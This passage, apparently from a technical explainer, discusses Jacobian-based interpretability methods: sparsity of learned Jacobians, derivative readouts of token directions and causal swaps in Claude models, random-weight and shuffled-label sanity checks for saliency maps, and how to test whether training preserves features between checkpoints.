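Farnik and colleagues then repeated the procedure on transformers with re-initialised weights. The Jacobian was sparser in the trained model, with or without the penalty, and the penalty had a larger effect there. This is better evidence of learned structure than the interpretability of the features alone, because Heap and colleagues had found that ordinary sparse autoencoders score about equally well on trained and random transformers.

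Farnik and colleagues measured sparsity as the share of entries above a fixed threshold, which also falls if all entries shrink. To separate sparsity from shrinkage, they compared several norms of the entries. Halving every entry halves all of these norms, whereas removing small entries barely changes the norms that depend mostly on the largest ones. They found that the penalty made the Jacobian slightly smaller but mainly sparser. This check concerns the penalty, and the comparison between trained and random models still relies on fixed thresholds, so a difference in the overall size of the entries may explain part of that result.

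Farnik and colleagues also tested whether the derivatives predicted the effects of larger input changes. They lowered active input features, whose median value was 2.5, by 1 and recorded the change in an output feature. The derivative predicted the size of the change almost exactly for 97.7% of 10 million pairs. In a smaller sample from another model, about 2% of pairs had a derivative near zero but a large change, usually because the output feature switched off along the way. These pairs have the same problem as $\tanh(20x)$. The result applies to single MLP blocks in this learned basis, so it doesn't show that a whole language model is nearly linear over such distances.

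### Directions in language models

A Jacobian can reproduce a network's output without measuring the network's sensitivity to its input. *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (2025) treats some terms as constants when differentiating, including the attention weights, the normalisation factors and part of the activation function. The resulting matrix, multiplied by the input, reproduces the model's output almost exactly for that input, but it is no longer the true derivative. For example, the Swish activation function is $x\,\sigma(x)$, where $\sigma(x)=1/(1+e^{-x})$. Treating $\sigma(x)$ as a constant gives a slope of $\sigma(x)$, which reproduces the output when multiplied by $x$. At $x=-1.28$ this slope is 0.22, while the true slope is about zero.

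*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a 2026 study of the Claude models, uses true derivatives, but of the final layer's activations with respect to those of an earlier hidden layer. It averages these Jacobians over token positions and 1,000 prompts, then multiplies the average by the matrix that produces the logits. For each token in the vocabulary, this gives a direction in the hidden layer that would make the token more likely if the activation moved along it. The study analyzes these directions, not the norm.

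It also tests whether the directions causally affect the model's answers. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the readout at intermediate layers included "spider", which is in neither the prompt nor the answer. Swapping the activation's components along the "spider" and "ant" directions changed the answer from 8 to 6. Over 50 prompts with an unspoken intermediate step, such swaps produced the intended answer 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in Claude Haiku 4.5.

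A component's size was a poor guide to its causal importance. For 90 such prompts, the study separately estimated the direction of the intermediate concept from average activations and split it into two parts. The part built from a few token directions typically explained 10–15% of the variance, but swapping it changed the answer as intended on 61% of prompts. Swapping the remainder changed the answer as intended on 28% of prompts, and this fell to 6% when the token components were held at their original values.

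A feature can also be present without affecting the task at hand. When the model read a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared in the readout whether the task was to name the language or to continue the text. Swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed the language the model reported, and when asked about a famous author in that language, the model answered Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish.

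The same tools can help distinguish the two ways of computing $(a+b)c$. For "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7", the readout in Claude Opus 4.5 showed 21, then 42, then 49 at successively later layers, which suggests that the model adds before it multiplies. Interventions on the activations confirmed that these values mattered at those depths. However, the method gives directions only for single-token concepts, and its readouts are mostly uninterpretable in the first third of the layers. Averaging can also hide a direction that makes a token more likely in half the contexts and less likely in the other half.

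### Random weights and shuffled labels

Adebayo and colleagues proposed two controls for saliency maps, which are images that highlight the pixels relevant to a classifier's decision. The simplest saliency map is the gradient of one logit, which is one row of the logit Jacobian. One control replaces trained weights with random ones, either cumulatively from the output layer backwards or in a single layer while the others stay trained. The other trains the same architecture on shuffled labels until it has memorised more than 95% of them. If a map hardly changes under either control, it can't explain what the original network learned.

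Plain gradients passed both tests. Guided backpropagation failed, although its maps look convincing. It sets negative entries to zero at each ReLU in the backward pass, and its maps stayed almost the same even when all the weights were random. They resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained network.

In the randomization test, integrated gradients changed much less when signs were ignored. After several blocks of an ImageNet classifier had random weights, the outline of a bird was still visible in the map, and the ranking of pixels by absolute value was still similar to the original. When the ranking included signs, its correlation with the original fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. The Jacobian norm also discards signs, because it squares every entry, so plain gradients passing the test is no evidence that their norm would pass.

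*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) later tested the same idea and also found that methods that leave the gradients unmodified are sensitive to random weights. It suggests that random weights may make the function less smooth and its gradients noisier. If so, a difference between trained and random networks could partly reflect noise, which is a reason to use more than one control.

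*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) extends the argument to other methods. Its title refers to a brain-imaging study in which a standard analysis found apparent responses to human emotions in a dead salmon. The paper reports a similar result for a language model with random weights. A simple classifier trained on the model's activations for 300 film-review sentences predicts better than chance whether a review is positive, although the language model has learned nothing about reviews.

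The paper recommends comparing findings with those from several kinds of altered network, including networks with one re-initialised block, randomly rotated activations or only partial training. Each comparison rules out a different explanation. For example, a random rotation tests whether a finding depends on individual neurons, and a partly trained checkpoint tests whether it depends on the later stages of training.

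### Testing a claim of preservation

A test should specify the two checkpoints, the layer, the inputs and the meaning of "preserved", along with the measurement details listed in the section on estimation. It should also fix in advance how large a change would count against the claim. If the claim covers training from the start, the earlier checkpoint has to be the network's own initial weights.

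The same measurements should be made on three control networks: one with re-initialised weights scaled to the same norm, one trained on shuffled labels, and one trained normally from a different random seed. If a control resembles the earlier checkpoint as closely as the later checkpoint does, the later checkpoint's resemblance is not evidence that training preserved the earlier features. The network from a different seed is the strictest control, because training can destroy a feature and then learn a similar one.

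Measures of size and scale-free measures are both necessary. Katende states a theorem that bounds the average response to noise by the product of the entropy version of the effective rank, the noise variance and a constant that depends only on the number of outputs. This can't be true, because multiplying the outputs by 10 multiplies the squared response by 100 but leaves the entropy unchanged. In Katende's experiments on MNIST and CIFAR images, the entropy was only weakly related to how much an image's gradients changed under small perturbations, and the correlation varied between seeds.

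Comparing directions requires both sides of the Jacobian. After the two classes are swapped in the small network, the sensitive input directions are exactly the same, but they now affect the opposite logits. The cosine similarity between the two Jacobians, treated as long vectors, takes both sides into account:

$$\frac{\sum_{i,j}J_{ij}J'_{ij}}{\|J\|_F\,\|J'\|_F}.$$

This measure is 1 for identical Jacobians and 0.33 for the swapped network at $(1,2)$. For hidden layers, the comparison makes sense only if the neurons' coordinates still mean the same thing. Comparing individual singular vectors is unreliable when their singular values are nearly equal, because a tiny change in the matrix can rotate the vectors by a large angle. Comparing the whole space they span avoids this problem.

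Derivatives also need checking against the effects of finite input changes of a realistic size, such as replacing a token or blending two images. This would show that $\tanh(20x)$ depends on its input. A change in the biases would show up in the outputs.

For hidden features, one can compare the activations of the two checkpoints on the same inputs. A common measure is linear centred kernel alignment,

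$$\frac{\|X^\top Y\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F},$$

where each row of $X$ and $Y$ contains one input's activations, after subtracting each neuron's average. It is 1 if the layers differ only by a rotation and an overall scale factor. A claim about individual neurons therefore requires comparing them one by one. Even a perfect match doesn't show that later layers use the activations in the same way.

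Testing causal steps requires intervening on hidden units. One can run the network on one input, replace a hidden activation with its value from another input, and compare the effect at the two checkpoints. In the small network at $(1,2)$, replacing $h_1$ with its value from $(2,1)$ changes the logits from $(4,2)$ to $(6,2)$. In the rotated version, replacing $a$ in the same way gives $(5,2.5)$. Replacing both units at once gives $(5,1)$ in both versions, so only the single-unit replacements distinguish them.

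An intervention that has no effect is harder to interpret. If an output depends on the maximum of two activations and they are equal, setting either one to zero changes nothing, but setting both to zero does. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this overdetermination and notes that redundant pathways in real networks can compensate for a removed part. Interventions should therefore cover groups of units as well as single units, and should be tested on inputs that were not used to choose those units.

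Different results count against different claims.

| Claim | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|
| Same sensitivity | The relative sensitivity changes by more than the limit set in advance |
| Same function | Outputs on new inputs differ by more than that limit |
| Same features | The activations are no more similar to the earlier checkpoint's than a control network's are |
| Same causal steps | Matched interventions have clearly different effects on the output |

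A network can pass one of these tests and fail another. If the outputs agree but the interventions have different effects, training has produced a different way to compute the same function. If the hidden features match but the outputs don't, the change is probably in the later layers.
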